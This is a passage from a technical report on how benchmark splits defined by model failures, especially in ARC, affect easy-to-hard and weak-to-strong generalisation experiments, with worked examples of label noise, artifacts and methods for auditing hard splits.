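*ExAct* (2025), a test about videos of skilled activities, uses a filter that targets artifacts more directly than AFLite does. The researchers give several language models the five answer options without the video and delete the item if more than 20% of the models choose correctly. These models can't succeed by understanding the video, so the filter is less likely than AFLite to delete items that are easy but free of artifacts. Wrongly labelled items can still survive, but most correctly labelled items without artifacts can too, so the share of wrong labels should rise less.

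## What these selections do to easy-to-hard experiments

Researchers have run easy-to-hard experiments on ARC with at least three definitions of "hard". They have used the Challenge Set as it stands, re-sorted all the questions by human measures, and ranked questions by how many language models fail them. Their conclusions range from very encouraging to rather discouraging, partly because of how they chose and compared questions.

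### Training on the Easy Set and testing on the Challenge Set

A reward model scores responses, and developers use the scores to train other models. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested whether a reward model trained on instructions people can judge is also right about instructions they can't. For each of 69 pairs of datasets, they fine-tuned LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta, on about 650 examples from one dataset and tested it on the other. The model had to pick the better of two responses, so guessing gives 50%. One pair goes from "arc_easy" to "arc_hard", apparently ARC's Easy and Challenge sets.

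They define difficulty by how many English speakers can evaluate the task. ARC's split fits this definition badly, since the average school grade of the questions is nearly the same in the Easy and Challenge sets.

Clymer and colleagues plot the accuracy for the ARC pair but don't give the number. They left the pair out of their final benchmark of 15 pairs, which they chose partly because ordinary fine-tuning generalised poorly on them. This suggests that the reward model did fairly well on ARC, though they also chose the 15 for variety.

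Even a high score on the Challenge Set would be weak evidence that the model had learned to judge whether a response follows the instruction, because a model that prefers correct-sounding answers would also do well. Such a model would do badly on another of their datasets, "wrong_arc", where the instructions apparently ask for an incorrect answer to a science question. A reward model trained on programming problems picked the right response on wrong_arc only 42% of the time, although the same base model reached 95% after training on wrong_arc directly.

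Training on the Easy Set also isn't training on easy questions alone, because some questions are in it only because one of the 2018 solvers guessed correctly. If there are 400 of these among the 5,197, a random training sample of 650 contains about 50 questions that are much like Challenge questions. Clymer and colleagues found that replacing as few as 6 of 650 training examples with examples from the test distribution often changed the result completely. The clearest cases were those where the original training data had misled the model about the task, so the effect on ARC could be much smaller.

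### Re-sorting the questions by human measures

Hase and colleagues merged ARC's Easy and Challenge sets, so their definitions of easy and hard did not depend on which questions the earlier solvers had failed. Of the 4,521 ARC questions with human annotations, they set aside 1,000 to calculate a model-based measure and ran their experiments on the other 3,521. By school grade, they counted grades 3 to 5 as easy and grade 8 as hard, and by expert rating, they counted a 1 as easy and a 3 as hard. For question or answer length, they used cutoffs at the 30th and 70th percentiles.

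They then tested Llama 2 70B on hard questions only, after giving it easy examples, hard examples or none. In the main experiments "training" meant putting about ten answered examples in the prompt, though they also trained small classifiers and fine-tuned the model. The supervision gap recovered, or SGR, compares the three scores:

SGR = (Easy − Untrained) / (Hard − Untrained)

It is 100% if easy examples help as much as hard ones, and 0% if they don't help at all. The estimates were all between 70% and 100%:

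| Dataset and measure of difficulty | SGR | 95% margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, school grade | 96% | 10 |
| ARC, expert rating | 98% | 36 |
| ARC, cognitive skill required | 100% | 20 |
| MMLU, high school or college | 97% | 59 |
| StrategyQA (trivia), reasoning steps | 72% | 93 |
| GSM8K (maths), reasoning steps | 79% | 60 |

The margins of error are very wide outside ARC. Hase and colleagues describe the results as statistically significant, but for MMLU and StrategyQA the p-value for a difference from zero is 0.08. The margins are wide because SGR divides by the gain from hard training, which can be small. On ARC as a whole, ten randomly chosen examples raised Llama 2 70B's score from 85.9% to 91.8%. With a gain of about 6 points, a one-point error in the easy-trained score moves SGR by 17 points.

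The ARC result for school grade is precise enough to take seriously. On each of the three ARC measures in the table, accuracy on hard questions varied by at most 0.2 points whether the examples were easy, medium or hard.

A high SGR can also mean that a measure doesn't separate easy questions from hard ones very well. If someone split ARC by coin toss, the "easy" and "hard" training sets would be equally useful and SGR would be about 100%. Hase and colleagues partly rule this out by showing that accuracy is lower on the questions each measure ranks as harder. They also find a high SGR for all of their measures, which is somewhat reassuring because the measures correlate only weakly and so pick out largely different hard questions.

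SGR did fall as the difficulty gap grew. On college-level MMLU questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade ARC questions as examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

Hase and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong training labels. They assumed that hard questions are mislabelled twice as often as easy ones, added errors in that ratio to MMLU training data, and trained a simple classifier on Llama 2's internal representations. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, training on easy data gave the better score on hard questions. This is a good argument for paying for easy data, but it also means that easy training can match hard training because the hard training labels are bad, even if little ability carries over.

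### Ranking questions by thousands of models

Kordi and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. Their difficulty scores come from the Rasch model, in which the probability that a language model with ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty β is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and a model whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. The study fitted the abilities and difficulties to results from a public leaderboard, sorted each of six datasets into ten equal groups by difficulty, and fine-tuned seven models on one group at a time. It then tested each fine-tuned model on the other nine groups and compared its scores with those from before fine-tuning.

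On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, training on the easiest tenth of questions helped with groups of similar difficulty but did much worse on the harder half. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks that earlier language models found difficult, training on the hardest groups lowered scores on easy questions. Gains were generally largest between adjacent groups, and training sometimes lowered scores when the gap in difficulty was large.

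Their ARC dataset has 1,170 questions, almost the same number as the Challenge Set's test portion, and the examples they print come from the Challenge Set. So they appear to have left out the Easy Set, which would make their "easiest tenth" the easiest questions among those that both 2018 solvers failed.

Training on ARC made almost no difference for any combination of groups. Kordi and colleagues count this as a failure to generalise across difficulty. But training on hard questions didn't help with neighbouring hard questions either, so there was no gain for easy training to recover, and SGR would be roughly zero divided by zero. This is compatible with the 96% that Hase and colleagues found. Hase and colleagues used a base model, which gains several points from a few examples, while Kordi and colleagues used models already trained to follow instructions.

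The ARC groups are also small, with 117 questions each. At that size, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 7 points, which could hide a modest gain. Kordi and colleagues left two other datasets out of their main results because models did not learn consistently from groups of fewer than 55 questions, and ARC's groups are only about twice that size.

Wrong labels probably don't explain the results on the other datasets. The researchers read samples from the hardest groups and found no systematic mislabelling. In GSM8K they found five wrong answers, under 4% of the hardest group. That is nearly four times the rate of about 1% for flawed answers in GSM8K overall, so wrong labels seem more common there. But if 4% of test labels are wrong and training has no effect on those items, a true gain of 10 points would be measured as 9.6. The reported decline is much larger than that 0.4-point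 difference.

One of their choices does tend to rank questions with wrong labels as hard, though. They tried a more flexible statistical model that allows for questions that even the best language models fail, but it placed questions that no model had answered in the middle of the difficulty scale. They regarded this as a mistake and chose the Rasch model, which puts such questions at the hard end, where broken questions are also likely to be. Their ranking hardly changed when they used only a quarter of the language models, but this doesn't show that the labels are right, since thousands of models can all fail the same broken question.

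Kordi and colleagues describe two 2024 studies that both used human difficulty but reached different conclusions. One, which used reinforcement learning, found that training only on easy tasks can beat training on all tasks. The other, which used fine-tuning and prompting, found hard data more effective for making models consistent. The training method may therefore matter as much as the difficulty measure.

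### How bad data changes the supervision gap recovered

In an example with scores invented for this report, a model's true score on hard questions is 60% with no training, 78% after easy training and 80% after hard training. Its SGR is then 18/20, or 90%.

| What is wrong with the data | Untrained | Easy | Hard | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.0% | 78.0% | 80.0% | 90% |
| 10% of test labels are wrong, and every model matches a tenth of those | 55.0% | 71.2% | 73.0% | 90% |
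| The same, but the hard-trained model matches 30% of the wrong labels | 55.0% | 71.2% | 75.0% | 81% |
| Hard training labels are noisy | 60.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 100% |
| Only hard training teaches an artifact | 60.0% | 78.0% | 84.0% | 75% |
| Easy and hard training both teach it | 60.0% | 82.0% | 84.0% | 92% |

Wrong test labels lower every score in the second row but do not change SGR. Each score becomes 90% of the true score plus the same small constant. Subtracting the untrained score removes the constant, and the division in SGR cancels the factor of 0.9.

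SGR can stay at 90% even when the models match the wrong labels at different rates. Suppose each model finds the truly correct option as often on mislabelled questions as on others, and otherwise picks each of the other three options equally often. Better models then match the wrong labels slightly less often, and the scores are 55.3%, 70.9% and 72.7%. SGR is still 90% because it stays the same whenever the measured score is a straight-line function of the true score.

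It changes if one kind of training teaches the mistakes that are in the test, as in the third row. This is a realistic worry because the hard training questions and the test questions usually come from the same source. If an exam board or a group of crowd workers kept making the same error, a model trained on the hard questions can learn that error and get credit for it on the test.

Noise in the hard training data makes easy training look better than it is. In the fourth row, easy training looks perfect, although the easy-trained model is no better than before. If the noise lowered the hard-trained model's score to 76%, SGR would be 113%.

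An artifact that only the hard training data contains has the opposite effect, and ARC may well have one. The search solver, which picks the option that best matches the question's words, was wrong on 99% of the Challenge test questions. A model trained on Challenge questions could learn to rule that option out. On a question it can't answer, ruling out one wrong option of four raises its chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 33%. If it has to guess on a fifth of the questions, its accuracy rises by about 1.7 points.

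Training on the Easy Set would teach the reverse, since the search solver's preferred option is correct for about three quarters of those questions. An easy-trained model might then choose more of the Challenge distractors. If this moved the easy-trained score from 78% to 76% and the hard-trained score from 80% to 82%, SGR would drop from 90% to 73% without any change in how hard the science is. Nobody seems to have tested whether language models learn this pattern. The possibility is a reason to be careful with experiments that use ARC's own split, but the effect would be much smaller in experiments that merge and re-sort the questions.

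The share of the gain that easy training recovers also depends on the untrained score. A model may score badly without training because it hasn't learned the test's answer format. Suppose a few trivial examples would raise the untrained score from 60% to 75%. Easy training would then recover 3 points out of 5, or 60%, instead of 18 out of 20, or 90%. Hase and colleagues checked for this effect on MMLU and StrategyQA, but not on ARC, by using trivially simple examples in the right format. They found that the difficulty of the examples also mattered, so the models weren't only learning the format.

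Other summaries of the same scores can differ widely. Clymer and colleagues divide the easy-trained score by the best score the model can reach when trained on the target task, which here gives 78/80, or 97.5%. They also divide the gain over the untrained score by that best score, which gives 18/80, or 22.5%.

### The size of the difficulty gap

Wrong labels distort the gap between easy and hard scores much more than they distort SGR. Suppose the easy-trained model truly scores 90% on easy questions and 78% on hard ones, a gap of 12 points. If 1% of the easy test labels and 10% of the hard ones are wrong, and the model matches wrong labels by the same rule as before, it scores 89.1% and 70.9%. The gap grows to 18 points, while SGR on the hard questions is still 90%.

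An experimenter with such a split could therefore report that training on easy questions recovers most of the benefit of training on hard ones, if three conditions hold. The hard training labels must be about as clean as the easy ones, neither training set can teach an artifact that the other lacks, and no model can have learned the test's particular mistakes. Even then, the experimenter couldn't report how much harder the hard questions are, or how much of a model's failure on them comes from a lack of ability.

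Comparing two training methods on the same hard test is usually safer still, because both are scored against the same wrong labels. These labels shrink the measured difference a little, so the experiment needs more questions to detect it. This becomes a serious problem when many of the labels are wrong. If 60% are wrong, as with the images that all 66 ImageNet classifiers failed, and both methods match the wrong labels equally often, a true difference of 5 points shrinks to 2.

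### An experiment that sorted ARC by a small model's errors

Researchers still use model failures to build hard splits for oversight experiments. In *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025), small models train on easy labelled questions and then label hard questions for a larger model. This is meant to imitate people supervising a system more capable than themselves. Agrawal and colleagues sorted two datasets by difficulty, ARC and QuaRTz (questions about how one quantity affects another). They trained Pythia-160M, a very small language model, on part of each dataset, recorded its errors on the rest, and repeated this until every question had a rating. For a set of maths questions, they used difficulty ratings that came with the data.

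The paper doesn't report SGR, but its scores for the larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, allow a rough estimate. It also repeats every experiment with random splits, a useful control because neither half is harder than the other.

| Dataset | Split | Untrained | Trained on the easy or first half | Upper bound | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | random | 45.5% | 56.0% | 59.4% | 76% |
| ARC | Pythia's errors | 34.0% | 45.4% | 51.2% | 66% |
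| QuaRTz | random | 60.0% | 83.5% | 88.8% | 82% |
| QuaRTz | Pythia's errors | 56.1% | 82.5% | 87.5% | 84% |
| Maths | random | 24.7% | 62.9% | 65.9% | 93% |
| Maths | supplied ratings | 26.7% | 49.0% | 60.9% | 65% |

On ARC, easy training recovers 66% of the benefit of hard training (the SGR). SGR is only 76% even when the split is random, so most of the shortfall has nothing to do with difficulty. The model used for the upper bound may have had more labelled data. The easy-to-hard split itself accounts for a loss of about 10 points on ARC, none on QuaRTz and 28 on maths.

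The QuaRTz split probably does little to separate hard questions from easy ones. In other experiments in the same paper, Pythia-160M got about 51% of QuaRTz questions right, and guessing gives 50%. A guessing model's errors are mostly luck, and the upper bound is only about a point lower on the "hard" half than on a random half.

The hard half of ARC is harder for Qwen2.5-7B, which scores 11 points lower on it than on the easy half before training. However, Agrawal and colleagues scored the answer options separately, so the difficulty the two models share may come more from that format than from the science.

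*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, also from 2025, treats all of ARC as easy. It trains a classifier on ARC to predict whether a model knows the answer to a question, then tests the classifier on datasets that include GSM8K. The classifier generalised somewhat across tasks and difficulties. But going from ARC to GSM8K changes the subject and the form of the answer as well as the difficulty, so the result can't show which of these changes limits the classifier.

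### Can a model's failures stand in for problems people can't label?

ARC Challenge questions do not seem much harder for people to label than Easy ones. Exam writers wrote the answer keys for both, often for the same tests, years before anyone ran the two solvers used to separate the sets. Nothing suggests that they found the Challenge keys harder to write. Training on Easy and testing on Challenge therefore shows how well a model generalizes to a different kind of question, when people could label both kinds.

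*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), by contrast, includes a task chosen because pretrained models are far better at it than people. Five annotators labelled 100 test examples and got only 60% right. Their labels were perfectly consistent, so checking whether people agree would not have revealed the problem. In an experiment on such a task, researchers have answers for scoring that human supervisors couldn't have provided, which is much closer to the situation that worries alignment researchers.

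Bowkis and colleagues have a similar distinction in mind when they discuss training on tasks that are easier to supervise. They give the example of writing, which has no clear criteria for success but which people can still judge reliably. An experiment that trained on writing and tested on research would vary how well people can supervise the work, which is almost the same for ARC's easy and hard questions.

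There is a good case for model-failure splits, however, when the supervisor in the experiment is itself a weak model. The questions it fails are the ones on which its supervision is bad, so their difficulty for humans doesn't matter. Hase and colleagues give a version of this argument for their model-based measure. They use four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to find questions that are hard for a weaker model, then test whether Llama 2 70B can answer them. They say this is meant to simulate a setting in which people can't label the hard problems.

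The defence requires the filter model to fail on roughly the same questions as the supervisor. ARC's solvers meet this condition only if the supervisor is something like a search engine. In the experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, Pythia-160M sorted the questions, but the supervisors were much larger Qwen models. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, scored 43% on the hard ARC questions and 54% on a random sample, so its labels were worse on the questions sorted as hard. But the match is loose, and on QuaRTz it scored almost the same on the hard questions as on a random sample.

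There is also a problem with using the supervisor itself as the filter model. If the hard split contains exactly the questions the supervisor got wrong, all its labels there are wrong. A real supervisor gets some hard questions right, but nothing marks which of its labels are correct. It would be more realistic to use several separate training runs to estimate how likely the supervisor is to fail each question, and then collect its labels from a new run. Hase and colleagues come closer to this by averaging over several models and amounts of training data.

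Neither approach removes wrong answer keys. If the supervisor is right and the key is wrong, the question still counts as a supervision failure. A student model that learns the supervisor's correct answer then loses a point, and the experiment understates how well the supervision worked.

Even if a weak model is a fair stand-in for a human supervisor, the usual datasets may make easy-to-hard methods look better than they are. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that they do, partly because every question has a definite answer and nothing in the data is more conspicuous to the model than the truth. The paper tests a range of methods on datasets without these advantages, including a classifier trained on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger.

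Canavan and colleagues asked for judgements of whether public political statements were factually correct. The labels from nearly every method, including that classifier, followed the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts. In another test, they mixed solutions to GSM8K problems with political value judgements that have no correct answer. The methods were about as confident about the value judgements as about the maths. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this mixture is unrealistic, and they didn't test ordinary fine-tuning, so the results don't directly contradict the high SGR that Hase and colleagues found.

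Model-failure splits include ambiguous items, so they resemble real unsolved problems more than an exam of unambiguous questions does. However, scoring against one official answer gives a model no credit for justified uncertainty.

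## How to build or check a hard split

Most faults in a hard split will show up in one of six checks. You can use them to build a new split or to decide whether to trust an old one.

### 1. Record the survival share

Dividing the number of questions left after the filter by the number before it gives the survival share f. If π is a rough guess at the share of wrong labels in the original pool, the share in the hard split is at most π/f.

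*ARCH-B* (Parikh and García del Castillo y López, 2026) tests whether models can tell that two images, such as a photograph and a floor plan, show the same building. A program generated 2,200 four-option questions, which were given to Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pixtral Large and GPT-4.1. All four models failed the same 147 questions (6.7%). If 2% of the 2,200 questions were broken and all four models failed every broken one, broken questions would make up 30% of the 147.

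Two researchers then reviewed every question that at most two of the models had answered correctly. They kept 40% of the questions that two models had answered correctly, 30% of those that one had, and 22% of those that none had. The percentages would fall this way if broken questions were more common among those that more models failed, but the researchers were also balancing the types of question, so the percentages don't measure how many questions were valid.

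This is only an upper bound, so a low value is reassuring, but a high value just means that somebody has to look at the questions.

### 2. Relabel a random sample of both splits

People should answer the sampled questions without seeing the official answers, the models' answers, or which split each question comes from. It's better to have two people answer each question, because their disagreements point to ambiguous items.

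Suppose reviewers find 20 wrong labels among 200 hard questions. The estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 15%. Halving the width of that interval would take about 800 questions.

The easy split needs the same audit, because the gap between the two scores depends on the rate of wrong labels in each split. Suppose a model scores 90% on the easy split and 80% on the hard one, and fails every question with a wrong label. Suppose also that 10% of the hard labels are wrong. If 2% of the easy labels are wrong, label errors account for 8 of the 10 points between the scores. If 10% of the easy labels are wrong, label errors account for none of the gap.

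Errors in the easy split can also raise a model's score, if it makes the same mistake as the key and the filter model.

Even a low error rate leaves many errors in a large split. Swayamdipta and colleagues ran their detector for mislabelled items on WinoGrande, and it flagged 31 of about 40,000 items. They judged 67% of the flagged items mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of a sample of unflagged items. At those rates, there would be about 20 bad items among those flagged and about 5,000 among the rest. The 13% is a rough estimate because the sample had at most 50 items, but even a 5% rate would mean about 2,000 bad items.

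Relabelling won't find mistakes that the new annotators share with the old ones, or faults in the scoring program. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a GSM8K question whose answer is $7, for which the program marked "$7.00" wrong. About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions were faulty as one public leaderboard ran them, about 28 of them because of the scoring. Auditors should therefore also read some of the answers that the program rejected.

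### 3. Compare what the splits contain

The easy and hard splits may differ in length, topic, source or question format, and any of these can produce a gap in scores. For example, 80% of the easy questions might have short answer options, compared with only 40% of the hard ones.

| | Short options | Long options | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy split | 90% | 70% | 86% |
| Hard split | 86% | 66% | 74% |
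| Hard split, reweighted to 80% short | 86% | 66% | 82% |

The overall gap is 12 points, but it is 4 points for options of similar length. The other 8 points come from the hard split having more long options.

Either matching or reweighting can make this correction. Suppose the hard split has 1,000 questions, 400 with short options and 600 with long ones. Matching keeps all 400 short-option questions and a random 100 of the long-option ones, which halves the test. Reweighting keeps every question but counts each short-option question twice and each long-option question as a third of a question. The margin of error is then about what 600 equally weighted questions would give.

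The remaining 4 points aren't necessarily due to difficulty, since the splits may differ in ways nobody measured. Matching can also remove real difficulty if questions with long options tend to involve more complicated science, so it is best to report the gap both before and after matching. Matching isn't possible if the two splits come from entirely different sources.

### 4. Filter with several model families and test on others

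This check shows whether the questions are hard for models in general or mainly for the models used to select them. On the finished ARCH-B questions, models not used in the filtering got 29% right where all four filter models had failed, 41% where one had succeeded, and 59% where two had. So the difficulty carries over to other models, but many of those were newer Claude, Gemini and GPT models, not models from new families.

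The filter models should also answer each question more than once. Three of the four ARCH-B filter models later answered the questions in the finished test again and gave 645 correct answers, while all four together had given only 565 during the filtering. Some of the original failures must have been one-off mistakes, or the result of a change in how the researchers ran the models.

Average scores are a poor test of whether filtering biases the results for the model families used as filters. *JMedEthicBench* compares 15 models from its filter families with three from other developers and attributes the large difference to the strength of the Claude and GPT models. That may be right, but average scores can't separate bias from ability. A better test is to compare how far each model falls between the unfiltered pool and the hard split, as Phang and colleagues did with rankings.

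This check can't detect wrong labels. If the answer key is wrong, good models from every family will fail the question, and the failure will look like difficulty that carries over from one family to another.

### 5. Hide the question

If a model can choose the right option without seeing the question, the item can be answered without the ability it is supposed to test. Running models on the options alone in both the easy and hard splits shows whether the easy questions are simply easier to guess.

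Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, did this with 11,990 questions from an examination for Ukrainian judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the four options, in eight random orders, and Ovcharov removed every question that Haiku got right at least five times. On the 8,128 questions left, Haiku scored 20.4%, which is below chance. GPT-5.6, also shown only the options, scored 51.5%. A split that passes this check with one model can therefore fail it with a stronger one.

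Scores without the question need a correction for models that favour one position. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, which looks slightly better than guessing, but it chose A 92% of the time and A was correct for 29% of the questions. If a model chooses position j with frequency q(j), and the right answer is there with frequency g(j), its habit alone earns

habit = Σ q(j) g(j)

The score from this habit is 28.7% for Llama, which leaves only half a point to explain, and 25.0% for GPT-5.6, which leaves 26.5 points.

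One can also put the right answer in each of the four positions in turn and average the scores. A model that ignores the content will average exactly 25%, however strong its position bias. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12% with the answer first and 65% with it last, but it averaged about 36%, so it was also using the content.

As with HellaSwag, a high score doesn't prove that a model is using an artifact. One question asks what a child under 14 may legally do alone. The right option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and a distractor has "various" instead of "minor". Someone who knows the Ukrainian civil code could recognise the legal phrase without seeing the question. Ovcharov found little sign of memorisation, another possible explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced a hidden distractor almost word for word in 8.6% of the cases tested, and it was no better at answering those questions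 blind.

### 6. Repeat the experiment with a measure that uses no model

School grade, expert ratings or the share of people who answer correctly can define a hard split without a filter model. If the supervision gap recovered is similar on one of these splits and the model-based split, the conclusion doesn't depend on the filter. If the results differ, the comparison doesn't show which is right.

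Human measures of difficulty also have faults. Parikh and García del Castillo y López collected 16 to 18 answers per question from members of the public, who got 35% right. Question types that were hard for people were only slightly more likely to be hard for models, with a rank correlation of 0.33. With only 11 types, the true correlation could easily be zero. The participants also weren't architects and got the same pay whether or not they were right, so their scores partly reflect inexperience and inattention.

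### Telling a hard question from a mislabelled one

Relabelling a sample gives an error rate but doesn't find the bad questions outside the sample. Researchers look for those using patterns in how models respond.

An early method uses training dynamics, the way a model's predictions change during training. The detector that Swayamdipta and colleagues ran on SNLI and WinoGrande used an item's confidence, which is the average probability p of its official label over E passes through the data. They also calculated the standard deviation, called variability:

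confidence = (1/E) Σ p(e)

variability = √[ (1/E) Σ (p(e) − confidence)² ]

If the labelled answer's probabilities over four passes are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, confidence is 0.15 and variability is 0.05. Mislabelled items often show this pattern, because the model keeps giving another answer a higher probability. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, confidence is 0.55 and variability is about 0.30, which suggests that the model has not settled on an answer. However, a correctly labelled question beyond the model's ability can have the same low confidence and low variability as a mislabelled one.

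They also found that a model trained only on the most variable 17% of WinoGrande did no better than chance until they replaced a tenth of those items with easy ones. In an easy-to-hard experiment, a model trained only on hard items could fail for the same reason, which would make training on easy items look better than it is.

Item response theory compares many models instead of following one. Kordi and colleagues used its simplest form, in which a question has only a difficulty, so a question that the best models fail just counts as very hard. The four-parameter version allows for another explanation:

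P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the probability changes with ability. The weakest models match the official answer with probability c and the strongest with probability d. For a sound question, d should be close to 1. If the key is wrong, better models should match it less often, and d should be close to 0. With a = 2, b = 1 and c = 25%, the two cases look like this:

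| Model's ability θ | Hard but correctly labelled (d = 1) | Mislabelled (d = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 26% | 25% |
| 1 | 63% | 13% |
| 3 | 99% | under 1% |

Weak models can't tell the two questions apart, so the method needs some models that are good enough to answer the hard one.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied this to 114 models and seven benchmarks, most of which ask which of several responses is best. They fitted each question twice, with d fixed at 1 and at 0, and flagged it if the second fit was better. Leaving aside questions that were a matter of taste, 95% of the 200 most suspicious were mislabelled. Of all 874 flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. About 18,000 questions were unflagged, so that 3% is about 550 bad questions, and the method seems to have found only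 somewhat more than half of all the bad ones.

These figures rely on GPT-5.4's judgement of arguments that other models gave for and against the official answer. Land and Bikel checked the most suspicious questions by hand and found that GPT-5.4 was usually right but sometimes accepted a label that was a matter of taste. If the other models all make the same mistake, GPT-5.4 may well make it too.

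They found three main sources of error:

- **Rules for building the benchmark.** For the question "How do I beat my wife in checkers?", the official better response refuses to help. The same benchmark also deliberately pairs very short responses with detailed but slightly flawed ones, and the short ones are sometimes too short to be any use.
- **Mistakes copied from older datasets.** In a GSM8K question, two neighbours each eat 4 apples a day for 30 days. The official answer is 150. The correct answer, 240, isn't even among the options in the multiple-choice version.
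- **Questions with no single best answer.** In one maths question, two options differ only by a space.

The method can also flag sound questions. Land and Bikel assumed that the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond were all correct, because only experts could check them, and the method flagged 6 of the 165. Experts wrote the wrong options to be tempting, and strong models may agree on one of them just as they would agree on the right answer to a mislabelled question.

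Simply ranking questions by how many of the ten strongest models give an answer other than the official one did nearly as well, with 91.5% of the top 200 mislabelled. Having many models helps either way. For the full method, precision among the top 100 was 98% with 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with 7. Truong and colleagues, who look for questions that models tend to get right when they get others wrong, recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. In their best case, 84% of the 50 questions they flagged were faulty.

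### What was left after cleaning 15 benchmarks

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked whether the last few errors on nearly solved benchmarks were real model mistakes. They gave questions from 15 benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model failed. They corrected wrong answers in the benchmarks and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. Of 300 GSM8K questions, they removed 26 and corrected one. Of 600 questions about pictures, they removed 352.

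| | Average errors per model, before | After | Share of errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

About half of the GSM8K errors were genuine, and some followed patterns that the bad questions had hidden. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time. The models tested date from January 2025 or earlier, so these particular mistakes are mostly of historical interest, but anyone who dismissed every remaining failure as a bad label would have missed them.

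Cleaning can also change rankings much more than it did in Guo's test on ImageNet-Hard. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the revision and second from the top afterwards.

Vendrow and colleagues call their error counts a lower bound because they inspected only questions where at least one model disagreed with the official answer. Truong and colleagues later found 16 more faulty questions in GSM8K, though they also counted scoring faults. In a split defined by model failures, checking only such disagreements would mostly improve the hard part, which is another reason to relabel a random sample of both parts.

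### What to do with the questions that fail

Correcting the label is the best option when the question is clear and people can establish the answer. One SVAMP question states that there are 14 bags of cookies and then asks how many bags there are. The official answer was 2, and changing it to 14 keeps a usable question in the benchmark.

Accepting several answers suits questions with a few defensible readings. In a GSM8K question, a carriage costs $15 for the first paid hour and "twice the cost" for each hour after that. Three paid hours come to $75 or $105, depending on whether the price keeps doubling, and marking either answer wrong would be unfair. In a multiple-choice test, though, accepting two options out of four raises the expected score for guessing from 25% to 50%, so comparisons between the splits have to account for the difference.

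When people disagree for good reasons and there isn't a short list of acceptable answers, one can score against the distribution of human answers. This requires many labels, so it is probably realistic only for a small test.

It is right to delete a question that nobody can answer, such as one in MMLU about a curve whose equations are missing. But deleting questions also changes what the split contains, as when filtering HellaSwag into GoldenSwag removed nearly all the video captions, so the comparison in step 3 has to be repeated afterwards.

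Some developers use a model to decide which questions to delete. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes dropping questions when a model that has seen the official answer judges that answer invalid or prefers a common alternative. It also treats a weak model beating a strong one as a warning sign. This filtering is reasonable for training data, where losing some good questions does little harm. In a hard test, it may remove the questions that the judging model gets wrong.

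Deleting every question that all models fail causes the same problem, though sometimes it would do no harm. Land and Bikel found 27 questions that all 108 of their generative models failed, of which 22 were mislabelled and 5 were a matter of taste. But most of these questions compared two responses to ordinary requests, which shouldn't be beyond every model. The two ARCH-B reviewers accepted 33 questions that all four filter models had failed. Yuan and colleagues' reviewers confirmed defects in only about 193 of the 695 questions that none of their models got right. Deleting all 695 would have removed up to 502 valid questions, the hardest in the benchmark.
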